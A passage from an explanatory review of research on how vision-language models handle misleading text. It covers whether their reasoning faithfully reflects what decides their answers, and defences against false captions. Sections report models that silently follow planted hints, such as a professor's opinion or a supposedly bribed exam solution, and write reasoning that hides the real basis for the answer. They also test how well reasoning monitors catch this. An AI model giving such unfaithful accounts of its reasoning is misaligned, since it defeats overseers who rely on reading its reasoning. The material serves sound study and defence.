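where the probabilities of all the answer letters add up to one. When a model ended with the right answer, the probability of the correct letter tended to rise over the steps. When it ended with a wrong answer, that probability fell, while the probability of the wrong letter stayed high or rose. Sorting the cases by their outcome guarantees that the two groups end up apart, but not that they separate early, which is what happened. Many models already favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few.

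These measurements came from reasoning limited to five steps. Without the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct settled on correct answers after 1.3 steps on average and on wrong ones after 1.9. The thinking variant settled on correct answers after 4.8 steps, but on wrong ones after 2.9.

To measure how much the reasoning corrects, they calculated

net gain = (wrong answers corrected / answers wrong at first) − (right answers overturned / answers right at first)

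The table shows the results of applying this formula to their published counts for 436 geometry problems. In one version, most of the information is in the text, and in the other, the whole problem is in the image.

| Qwen3-VL-8B variant and version | Right before reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, mostly text | 272 | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.48 |
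| Instruct, image only | 153 | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.21 |
| Thinking, mostly text | 127 | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.56 |
| Thinking, image only | 108 | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.35 |

The researchers conclude that training to reason makes a model better at correcting itself. But before reasoning, the thinking variant was right in only 25% to 29% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Much of its gain therefore came from working out an answer it didn't yet have rather than giving up a wrong one. After reasoning, it got fewer of the mostly textual problems right than the instruct variant did (307 against 338), and almost the same number on the image-only version.

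Both variants had a smaller net gain when the model had to get all its information from the image. The researchers write that instruct models gain most in that setting, but this one did not.

One geometry problem shows how an answer can come before its stated reason. Two lines cross, and the angle in question lies opposite an angle of 50°, so it is also 50°. Before reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured 50°. After an opening remark that the problem was about two intersecting lines, it favoured 130°. In the next step it correctly stated that neighbouring angles at a crossing add up to 180°. In the step after that, it treated the two angles as neighbours, the mistake that would justify 130°. The model had already switched to 130° before it wrote the mistake that a reader would naturally blame for the wrong answer.

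### Two ways of reading the same reasoning

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues then tested whether a reader could detect the influence of misleading text. They used the image-only geometry problems, so that a hint was the only text that pointed to an answer. In one version, a Stanford professor had indicated a wrong option. In others, the user guessed it, the model had supposedly bribed someone for the exam solution, or a line of debugging output gave it away. The researchers kept problems that a model usually solved without a hint and sampled ten replies under each condition. They measured the effect of a hint as

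effect = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

For example, if a model chose the hinted option in 45% of replies with the hint and 5% without it, the effect would be 40 percentage points. All the hints except the debugging line consistently had an effect, and the professor's opinion had a larger effect than the user's.

Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the reasoning in two roles. As a hint monitor, it received the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. As a modality monitor, it received no hint and judged only whether the reasoning was grounded in the image. The researchers scored each monitor on how many influenced and uninfluenced answers it correctly identified. Random guessing would score 0.25 and perfect judgement 1.

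The modality monitor generally did better on two Qwen2.5-VL instruct models, while the hint monitor generally did better on two Qwen3-VL thinking models. The thinking models mentioned hints more often, but they also wrote long passages about the diagram, which made their reasoning look grounded in the image even when the answer came from the text. The two pairs belong to different generations of Qwen, so training to reason may not explain the whole difference.

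In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, which wasn't among the options. It then chose the hinted answer, 90°, without explanation. The hint monitor classified the model as having ignored the hint because the reasoning didn't mention it. The modality monitor detected that the answer didn't follow from the calculation.

In another case, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of 2√3 and matched it to option D, then wrote that the professor favoured C and answered C. The hint monitor caught this, but the modality monitor classified the answer as grounded in the image. The switch was visible in the reasoning, and the modality monitor's instructions say that an answer contradicting the model's observations is not grounded, so the monitor was wrong. In a small check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same when used as the modality monitor, so the difficulty isn't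 limited to one monitor model. The modality monitor is also more realistic than the hint monitor, because people who read a model's reasoning in practice seldom know which misleading text to look for.

### Removing an object from the picture

A researcher can also remove visual evidence instead of adding false text. In an experiment described in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), an image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph and filled the gap. If the model's answer then changes, the object mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The researchers kept 2,841 pairs of pictures with general-knowledge questions and 2,466 pairs in which the model had to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, and they tested eight open models.

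They measured the shift between the answer probabilities p for the original picture and q for the edited one:

shift = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

If the probabilities of three answers move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is ½ (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. The main score is the correlation between this shift and whether either explanation mentions the object. A score of 0 means the explanations mention influential objects no more often than irrelevant ones.

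| When the model explained | General-knowledge questions | Picture and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| After answering | 0.30 | 0.26 |

All these averages are low. Explanations written after the answer scored higher for every model on both sets, even though they can't have produced the answer. The score therefore measures whether an explanation names evidence that mattered, which is only one part of faithfulness.

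Noise may also explain some of the gap. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. This shifted Qwen3.5-9B's probabilities by 0.079 when the model reasoned first, more than half of the 0.138 shift from removing an object. When the model answered first, the shifts were 0.035 for redrawing and 0.096 for removal. Reasoning seems to make answers less stable in general, and shifts unrelated to the removed object weaken the correlation even if the explanations reflect what decided the answer just as well.

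A simpler yes-or-no score made every model look faithful. It counts a failure only if the top answer changes and the explanations don't mention the object. On the picture-and-sentence task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 96.0% when it explained afterwards and 91.9% when it reasoned first. But in the 500-picture sample, removing an object changed the top answer in only 9.4% and 13.8% of cases, respectively. If those rates hold for the whole set, the model failed to mention the object in about 43% and 59% of the cases where its answer changed.

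### Replacing the close-ups a model looks at

Some vision-language models can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason, and the close-ups become part of the reasoning. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, use the close-ups. In one test, they replaced each close-up with a part of the image that barely overlapped with the original region, and left the written steps unchanged. In another, they kept the close-ups and had GPT-4o add mistakes to the written steps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about small details in large images.

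| Model and test | Mistakes in the text | Wrong close-ups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

Changing the text always causes a statistically significant loss, while changing the close-ups has no significant effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning. However, the comparison favours the text, because the unchanged steps may already describe what the correct close-up showed, and the models still have the full picture. A model that ignores an irrelevant close-up and answers from the full picture is right to do so, but it looks unfaithful by this measure.

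Their check of the original close-ups avoids that problem. On V* Bench, GPT-4o judged that DeepEyes' close-ups supported DeepEyes' answer in 50% of cases, and GPT-4o could answer correctly from the close-ups alone in 59%. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26% and 41%. The close-ups would therefore often mislead a user who takes them as the evidence behind an answer.

The researchers trained another model with a reward for close-ups that are enough on their own to answer the question. Wrong close-ups lowered this model's accuracy on V* Bench by 3.7 points, a significant loss. But mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points, more than twice the loss for Pixel-Reasoner, so the new model relied more on its text as well.

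### Why one score is not enough

In the earlier example, the picture shows three cups and the inserted step counts four. A model can continue from the false count and answer four, so that its reasoning and answer agree but are both wrong. It can also drop the false count without comment and answer three, which is right, but someone reading the reasoning would expect four. Or it can write that the earlier count was wrong because the picture shows three, and answer three, which is the only case where the answer is right and the reasoning explains it.

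*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) scores whether a model's reply is faithful to its reasoning. It inserted false reasoning into 12 open text-only models on 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and other fields. A reply has stance consistency if each part reaches the same conclusion as the part before, or explicitly identifies the error that justifies a change. The inserted reasoning has causal influence if it changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer. A reply counts as faithful if it has stance consistency, the inserted reasoning has causal influence, and the model's original reply was also consistent.

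The table applies these and other measurements to the cups, for a model that answers three when nobody inserts anything.

| Measurement | Follows the false step | Ignores it silently | Names and refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the reply have stance consistency? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the insertion change the answer? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the reasoning name the error? | No | No | Yes |
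| Does the reply pass Han and colleagues' combined score? | Yes | No | No |

A model that follows the false step wrongly answers four, so checking correctness identifies that model but doesn't distinguish the other two. Every other row also gives the same result for two of the three replies. The combined score passes the model that follows the false step and fails the one that refutes it, because the inserted step doesn't change the refuting model's answer. Apple's consistency score compares only the last conclusion with the answer, so it would pass even a model that silently recounts the cups before concluding.

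Even with a finer scale, a single average score can't determine what shares of replies follow the false step, ignore it silently and refute it. The three shares add up to 1, so two of them can vary freely, and one number can't fix both. If these replies earned 0, ½ and 1 point respectively, an average of ½ could mean that a model always ignored false steps silently, or that it followed half of them and refuted the other half.

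If these are the only three outcomes, two measurements are enough to calculate the share of each. The simplest pair is the override rate, which gives f, and the rate of open refutation, which gives r. Then s = 1 − f − r. Accuracy and stance consistency also give all three shares. If a model is right in 60% of cases and consistent in 50%, then f is 40%, r is 50% − 40% = 10%, and s is 50%.

About half of all replies passed in Han and colleagues' tests, from 24% in code generation to 70% in legal questions. Most failures came from inconsistency, including silent corrections. Qwen3-32B had the highest score, 73%, but that is no reason to trust it, since a model can score well by following false reasoning coherently. Adding reinforcement learning after training on examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers suspect that rewards for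 correct answers make reasoning less coherent. But the combined score would also fall if the models had become better at resisting false steps, so the drop alone doesn't show that their reasoning became less coherent.

### Naming a cue and following it anyway

Real replies don't always fit these three outcomes. The thinking model that calculated 2√3 had the right answer in its reasoning and mentioned the professor's hint, but still gave the wrong answer.

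Models can contradict their own reasoning even without misleading text. For *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models how much of an object must be red before they would call it red, then showed them partly coloured drawings. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a typical colour. In one case it set the threshold at 50%, noted that an apple was predominantly white, and still called it red. People also broke their own rules. They set thresholds averaging 52% to 60%, but started using the colour's name when around 26% to 33% of the object was coloured. The researchers attributed this to people's known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, whereas the models could estimate them accurately.

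Because such cases occur, researchers need to record both the model's answer and what it disclosed in each reply. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, did this with questions such as what colour an eight-sided shape is. They marked a wrong option in the image, and in another condition added a written hint for the same option. The table counts replies only to questions that each model answered correctly without any cue.

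| Model and cue | Followed and named | Followed silently | Resisted and named | Resisted silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, marks | 4 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, marks and text | 43 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, marks | 6 | 2 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, marks and text | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Naming a cue doesn't show whether a model rejected it. Qwen3.5-9B named at least one cue in every reply and still followed the cues half the time. With the written hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors fell from 40 to 6, but its total errors rose from 44 to 49 out of 50.

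In 35 of the 49 errors Qwen2.5-VL-7B made when both cues were present, its reasoning mentioned the text but not the marks in the image. Rahimiakbar and colleagues can't tell whether the model failed to detect the marks or detected them but didn't mention them.

Asking a model to disclose more did not reliably improve its answers. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cue, its silent errors on 40 matched questions fell from 6 to 0, but it still made 39 errors. On recoloured photographs, errors rose from 83% to 95% with the same request.

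Small tests of newer closed models gave mixed results. When both cues were present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 questions about shapes and mentioned them every time. The tasks and procedures differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested whether good reasoning helps because of its steps or because of the answer it contains. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and replaced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning with what it had written when no cue was present. Correct answers rose from 3 to 30. When they supplied only the earlier answer, without any reasoning, the model got 38 right. When they supplied the earlier reasoning with the answer removed, it got 1 right. This shows that when new reasoning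 changes an answer, the model may only be copying the conclusion. It doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning is useless, because the edited text was mostly generic.

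## Defences applied while the model answers

Rahimiakbar and colleagues could replace misleading reasoning with what the same model had written without the cue, but in practice nobody has such a clean copy. In VisualSwap, models regained much of their lost accuracy when a user asked them to look again, but users have little reason to ask unless something seems wrong. Researchers have therefore built defences that run automatically while a model answers. These leave the model's own weights unchanged, and they usually have to work without information about whether the text is false.

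### Going back to selected video frames

*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* proposes a defence called Active Visual-Context Refinement. It works as a loop:

1. The model reasons as usual until it becomes uncertain and writes a special marker that requests a check.
2. It names a start and end time, and the software shows it the frames from that part of the video. If the times are not in a valid format, the model gets the whole video again.
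3. It continues reasoning with those frames.
4. When a stretch of reasoning ends in a correction or has become repetitive, the model writes a short factual summary of it. The researchers call this folding.
5. An evaluator then looks for signs of doubt and for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. If it finds any, the model has to start again and consult the video.

According to the paper's introduction, folding physically removes the wrong text from the context, but according to its method section, the software keeps the history and appends the summary to it. If the wrong text stays in the context, it can still influence the answer. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, the largest thinking model got 80 questions wrong both before and after the image swap, and it repeated its old mistake on 72 of them.

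The researchers tested the loop on the LogicGraph set, with a false entity in the first or second step. They compared it with two simpler methods. Visual Focus is an instruction to pay attention to the surroundings and to what people do. In Textual Check, the model forms a hypothesis and verifies it in writing, but receives no new frames. The table shows averages over two models, Keye-preview and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and both positions of the false entity.

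| Method | Correct answers | Contamination | Explicit reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.5% | 86.0% | 1.0% |
| Visual Focus | 34.5% | 84.0% | 1.5% |
| Textual Check | 35.0% | 81.3% | 4.3% |
| Full loop | 42.0% | 63.0% | 26.0% |
| Loop without new frames | 33.8% | 83.8% | 1.5% |
| Loop without folding | 39.3% | 67.0% | 20.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from looking at new frames. Without them, the loop does hardly better than no defence. Without folding, accuracy is still almost 6 points higher than with no defence. Folding adds about 3 points, which could be chance because each condition had only 100 questions.

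For errors in the first step, explicit reflection rose to 29% for Keye-preview and 31% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but contamination was still 63% and 51%. Contamination had fallen by 27 and 28 points, while correct answers rose by only 11 and 8 points, so either some replies rejected the false object and still reached a wrong answer, or the models had already been answering some questions correctly despite contaminated reasoning.

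What triggers the checks may explain why so much contamination remains. A check begins when the model is uncertain, but the LogicGraph protocol selects false details to which the model assigns high probability. The final evaluator checks for doubt and contradiction, so it would accept a reply that goes from the false detail to a wrong conclusion without either.

Every reasoning chain in these tests contained an error, so the results don't show how often the loop would disturb correct reasoning. It might do so, because *ReGround* (2026) found that looking again without a specific detail to check can make a model reconsider its conclusions and lose accuracy.

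### Replacing the record of what the model sees

*Keep the Image in Mind* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which corrections replace mistakes instead of being added after them. The model keeps a "Visual Board" with three lists: what it sees in the image, what it is unsure about, and what it has worked out. It rewrites all three lists each time it submits an answer, so it can drop a mistaken observation. It can also zoom in on part of the image or send a neutral question about the whole image to a visual tool. A second language model, the critic, receives the lists but not the image, and checks whether the conclusions follow from the recorded facts. The process runs for up to three rounds.

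In one geometry problem, the model worked out that the central solid was an octahedron but listed option A as a tetrahedron, so it answered "None of the above". After the critic pointed out the conflict, the model inspected option A again, corrected the list and chose A. The researchers note that most updates to the Board keep or extend what is already there rather than correct it.

On 500 geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 58.8% correctly with the Board, compared with 49.4% with free-form notes and 51.4% with a critic and retries but no notes. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.8%, 35.8% and 30.0%. The model could also rewrite the free-form notes, so the Board's advantage over them comes from separating observations from inferences, not just from being able to delete mistakes.

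The Board uses roughly 43,000 to 56,000 tokens per question, though retries without the Board use even more. The critic is worth using only for weaker models. Removing it lowered accuracy by 12 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8 points for the 8-billion one, but Qwen3.8-Flash did slightly better without it and used less than half the tokens.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a critic without the image can miss a wrong observation that is consistent with everything else. If the Board wrongly lists two cups on the left and two on the right, and the reasoning concludes that there are four, the critic has no inconsistency to detect. The researchers tested only errors that arose during normal use, not inserted ones.

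### Recording what the image shows before reading the text

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) describes a defence against false captions and other supplied text, called System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA). It makes two separate calls to the same model and relies on the fact that text cannot influence a model that hasn't received it yet.

In the first call, the model acts as a witness. It receives the image and the question but not the text, describes what it sees, and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. In the second call, it acts as an arbiter and receives the question, the witness's report and the text, but not the image. Its instructions are to trust the report if the confidence is above 0.7 and the report contradicts the text. It may rely on the text if the confidence is below 0.4 or if the witness reported that the relevant part isn't visible. These thresholds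 appear only in the prompt, and no program enforces them.

Lai and Huang tested S2VA on 499 pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, and 499 ordinary photographs. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a true sentence, a false one and an irrelevant one. The table shows accuracy on the odd pictures when the models received the false sentence, except in the first column, where they received no sentence. In the "leaky" version, the witness also receives the text.

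| Model | Image only | Image and text together | Witness's report alone | Leaky version | S2VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
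| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

S2VA worked better than reading the image and text together for every model except Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct. GPT-5.1 improved most, adopting the false sentence in 8% of its answers, down from 92%.

Withholding the text explains only a small part of the improvement. On average, the six models scored 49% when they read the image and text together, 70% with the leaky version, in which the witness also sees the text, and 76% with S2VA. More than half of the 6-point difference between the leaky version and S2VA comes from GPT-5.1, and Kimi-K2.5 did better when the witness had the text. The difference may also overstate the effect of withholding the text, because the leaky witness's instructions encourage it to use the text to identify objects.

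### What the question asks for

The low scores in the first column suggest a problem with the test. Many of the questions ask what is typical, such as "What food is usually heated in a microwave?" The researchers count "ice cream" as correct because it is in the picture, but "leftovers" is a sensible answer to the question as worded. This ambiguity may be why five of the six models scored higher with a false sentence than with none. The prompt that came with the sentence also told the models to prioritise the image if there was a conflict, which suggested that the question was about the picture.

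S2VA's arbiter is explicitly instructed to answer about the given image, not about what is typical, so part of S2VA's gain probably comes from clarifying the question. A similar instruction without separate stages raised GPT-5.1 from 7.9% to 50.5%. Asking it to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately, then state whether they conflicted, raised it to 73.5% in a single call. A two-call version that told the model only to use its best judgement in a conflict reached 11.8%. The wording of the instructions seems to matter at least as much as the number of calls.

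### When S2VA loses useful information

With true sentences, S2VA averaged 72% on the odd pictures, 4 points less than with false ones. This suggests that the arbiter does not weigh the text as evidence, because true sentences should then help more than false ones. A sentence that contradicts the report may prompt the arbiter to answer about the image, while a true sentence that agrees with the report does not. Whatever the reason, true text did little to improve the models' accuracy.

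S2VA can also lose details that a model would otherwise have found in the image. The arbiter can't see the image, so it depends on the witness's report, which may describe the right object too vaguely. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct correctly identified a cricket when it read the image and text together, but answered "grasshopper or katydid" with S2VA. In other cases, it described a rabbit-shaped tag as rectangular or square, and reported no visible tool where there was a screwdriver. A true caption might supply the missing detail, but the arbiter's instructions favour a confident report over a caption that conflicts with it.

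The confidence ratings offer little protection against this. In a simulation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lai and Huang used S2VA's answer only when the witness's confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise used the answer from reading both together. Accuracy hardly changed until the threshold passed 0.85, probably because few reports had a lower rating. If so, a rule for confidence below 0.4 would rarely apply.

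Results also depend on who writes the false text. For 100 of the odd pictures, the researchers had GPT-4o write new sentences.

| Model | Image and false text together | S2VA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 84% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88% | 72% |

With these sentences, GPT-5.1 no longer collapsed, and S2VA made the other three models less accurate. S2VA also takes about 1.5 times as long as a single call.

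In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, Pressure-Blind Visual Arbitration, in cases where a user disputes a model's moral judgement of a picture without giving new evidence. Models abandoned fewer judgements with this method, but prompting them to reason step by step from what the picture shows worked best. That prompt cut the rate of abandoned judgements from 27% to 0.7% on one test set and from 61% to 2% on another.

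### Deciding how far to trust a caption

S2VA treats every text the same way. *GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) instead adjusts a caption's influence for each question. The models wrote these captions themselves, but even so, the captions could lower accuracy. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, a caption reduced the accuracy of a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 61.2% to 51.3%.

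Adding a caption raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points when it mentioned what the question was about, and lowered it by 5 to 15 points when it didn't. On questions about small details, 14% to 21% of the answers that models got right without a caption became wrong with one. Text can therefore override a correct reading of the image without making any false claim. For example, one model could read the colour of a milk jug's cap, but answered incorrectly after receiving a caption that did not mention the cap.

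GEASS runs the model once with a caption of the image and once without it, then combines the two sets of answer scores. The caption gets more weight if the model's confidence was low without it and is much higher with it. The more confident the model was without the caption, the stronger the support the caption needs to change the answer. GEASS improved the accuracy of four models on two benchmarks, using about 2.3 times the normal computation.

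Li and Zhang did not plant false captions. A plausible false caption can make a model more certain, so GEASS would have to rely on the model's confidence in its own reading. That confidence is a weak safeguard in some models. In the Apple study, the initial confidence of Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker was a poor predictor of whether they would keep a correct answer after false reasoning.

### Moving attention at the final answer

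Pan and colleagues designed Text-to-Visual Evidence Reallocation (TVER) for cases where the model has already written a false step and it is too late to withhold the text. The method is based on their finding that the image often still favours the correct option at the end of wrong reasoning. It leaves the reasoning as it is and changes only how the model produces the final answer.

The model first answers normally, while the software records its attention weights and internal vectors. The software then marks the text that probably led to this answer. For a multiple-choice question, it marks the chosen option wherever it appears in the question or reasoning, and the last sentence or line of the reasoning.

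Next, it looks for the parts of the image that matter to the question. Each image patch receives a score:

r = rank(similarity to the question and options) − rank(attention from all the text)

Both ranks run from 0 to 1. The subtraction removes patches that attract attention whatever the question is. In an invented example, one patch ranks 0.9 for similarity and 0.3 for general attention, so it scores 0.6. Another ranks 0.95 for similarity and 0.9 for general attention, so it scores 0.05. The software keeps the highest-scoring quarter of patches.

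The model then writes its answer again, but in the last two thirds of its layers, the software moves some attention from the marked text to the selected patches:

m = min(0.6 × M, 0.20)

M is the share of attention on the marked text, and m is the amount to move. If the text has 30% of the attention, the software moves 18 percentage points. If it has 50%, the cap limits the move to 20 points.

Pan and colleagues tested TVER with six open models on five benchmarks. It improved accuracy in all 30 combinations, by 2.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected only 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers across the benchmarks, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong.

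The gain in accuracy depended on which patches received more attention. In tests with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, moving attention to the selected patches raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while spreading it over the whole image raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Moving it to random patches added 0.4 points, no more than asking the model to answer again. In VisualSwap, doubling attention to the whole image recovered less than half of the loss, and choosing the relevant regions might have recovered more.

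TVER needs about 1.3 times the normal computation and access to the attention weights, which customers of closed models don't have. VISTA, which steers the model towards visual information as it writes, needs less computation and scored almost as high as TVER on TreeBench, a set of questions about visual details (41.0% against 41.7%). Combining the two worked better than either alone.

TVER takes attention away from whatever answer the model chose, without testing whether the reasoning is false. It can't help if the model never extracted the necessary detail from the image, or if the mistake isn't visual. When TVER corrects an answer, it also creates a new problem for anyone who reads the reasoning, which still contains the argument for the wrong option and no explanation of why the answer differs.

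### Testing which answer the evidence supports

A defence can make a model use more visual evidence without making it use that evidence correctly. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) describes CROSS-Bench, a set of 28,000 questions that tests for correct use. In one picture, a boy in orange holds a blue umbrella and a woman in black holds a red one. If the question is about the boy's umbrella, a close-up of it should make "blue" more likely. A close-up of the woman's umbrella should have no effect, even if the model correctly reads it as red. If the question changes to the woman's umbrella, that same close-up should make "red" more likely.

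The researchers measured the last case with two scores:

transfer = rise in the new answer's probability / rise that valid evidence first gave the old answer

leakage = rise in the old answer's probability / the same original rise

They measured every rise against the probabilities the model gave for the original question without extra evidence, and capped transfer at 1 for each question. In an invented example, the model first gives "blue" a probability of 0.50 and "red" 0.30. A close-up of the boy's umbrella raises "blue" to 0.70, a rise of 0.20. When the question and close-up are changed to the woman's umbrella, "red" is 0.42, a rise of 0.12, and "blue" is 0.54, a rise of 0.04. Transfer is therefore 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, and leakage is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2.

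The paper also presents a method called RIVET, which adds trained components to an unchanged vision-language model. It works out which facts the question requires and collects observations, keeping a record of which object each one concerns and how certain it is. It then combines them separately for each possible answer. Finally, it sets how strongly they affect the result:

P_final ∝ P_without^(1 − a) × P_with^a

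P_without and P_with are an answer's probabilities without and with the observations, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Because a is the same for every answer, this last step can weaken the effect of the evidence but can't make the evidence favour a different answer.

The table compares RIVET with DeepEyes, which zooms in on images, and with two other ways of combining observations. Unconstrained Fusion lets a trained network combine the observations freely. Capacity-matched Fusion resembles RIVET but pools the evidence regardless of which answer is being considered.

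| Method | Correct answers | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 75.1% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Unconstrained Fusion | 84.6% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Capacity-matched Fusion | 84.3% | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The most accurate method was the worst at directing evidence to the right answer. After the question changed, most of its effect stayed with the old question. In another experiment, shuffling RIVET's record of which observation belonged to which object lowered accuracy on the full test only from 71.3% to 71.0%, but lowered transfer from 0.65 to 0.30. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a defence has tied answers to the right part of the image.

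In Transfer, the question changes together with the evidence, and a new question can shift the probabilities by itself. The researchers therefore also kept the question the same and compared relevant evidence with evidence about the wrong object or role. Relevant evidence helped RIVET and Capacity-matched Fusion about equally, but irrelevant evidence influenced RIVET only about a third as much.

RIVET improved the accuracy of four models by 5.7 points on average. It needs a fixed list of possible answers, and a misreading in the correct format can pass its checks. The researchers leave contradictory evidence to future work, so their results don't show whether RIVET would resist a false caption. The same test could measure that resistance if a false caption replaced the close-up.

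### When false text is plausible and other text is true

Only Active Visual-Context Refinement and S2VA have results for text written to be plausible but false. With Active Visual-Context Refinement, more than half of the replies were still contaminated. S2VA resisted such text much better in most models, but it did not benefit when the text was true. Active Visual-Context Refinement has no results for true text.

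Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the text is true. When GPT-5.1 read the image together with a sentence from GPT-4o, it got 93% of the questions right if the sentence was true and 68% if it was false. S2VA scored 85% with false sentences. This comparison assumes it also scores 85% with true ones, which is generous because it did worse with true sentences in the main test. If a share q of the sentences is true, reading both together gives an accuracy of 68 + 25q percent, which exceeds 85% when q is above 0.68. On pictures like these, S2VA would therefore make GPT-5.1 less accurate if more than about two thirds of the sentences were true.

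An ideal defence would apply S2VA only where it helps. Lai and Huang tried to predict this for each case, using both kinds of picture and true, false and irrelevant sentences. Over five models, their selection method averaged 71.3%, against 55.8% for never using S2VA and 75.3% for always using it. Perfect selection would have reached 82.2%, but the signals they used were not good enough to beat always using S2VA.

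General warnings have a similar drawback. Zhao and colleagues found that correct captions helped models substantially, but adding a disclaimer reduced this benefit. Rabby and colleagues found that models which more often corrected wrong judgements under pressure also abandoned more right ones.

There is little evidence on how TVER, GEASS or the Visual Board would handle deliberately misleading text. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) used misleading captions to test visual contrastive decoding, a method that Pan and colleagues compared with TVER. The method protected models less well than training them to rely more on the image did.

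For developers who can't retrain their model, Lai and Huang recommend measuring performance with and without S2VA on a small sample from the same model and source of text. The comparison would show whether the captions a model receives in practice are reliable enough to be worth reading alongside the image.

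## Training models to keep to the image

Developers who can retrain a model can also change how it reasons. Retraining costs more at the start but can add little or nothing to the cost of each reply. Deciding what to reward is difficult because the usual training for reasoning models checks only the final answer.

### Why rewarding right answers need not reward looking

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better replies more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reply with the others in its group:

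Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R

Rᵢ is the reward for reply i. Aᵢ, its advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that reply. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question about three cups. Four are right and get a reward of 1, and four are wrong and get 0. The rewards' mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right reply has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training reinforces all the right replies equally, even if the model counted the cups in one, copied the number from a caption in another, and guessed in a third.

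Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested how much this kind of training depends on the images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems, but replaced every diagram with a blank image. In another run, they gave each problem a randomly chosen diagram. Both models still became more accurate on ordinary test problems with the correct diagrams. In some experiments, training on corrupted data worked better than normal training.

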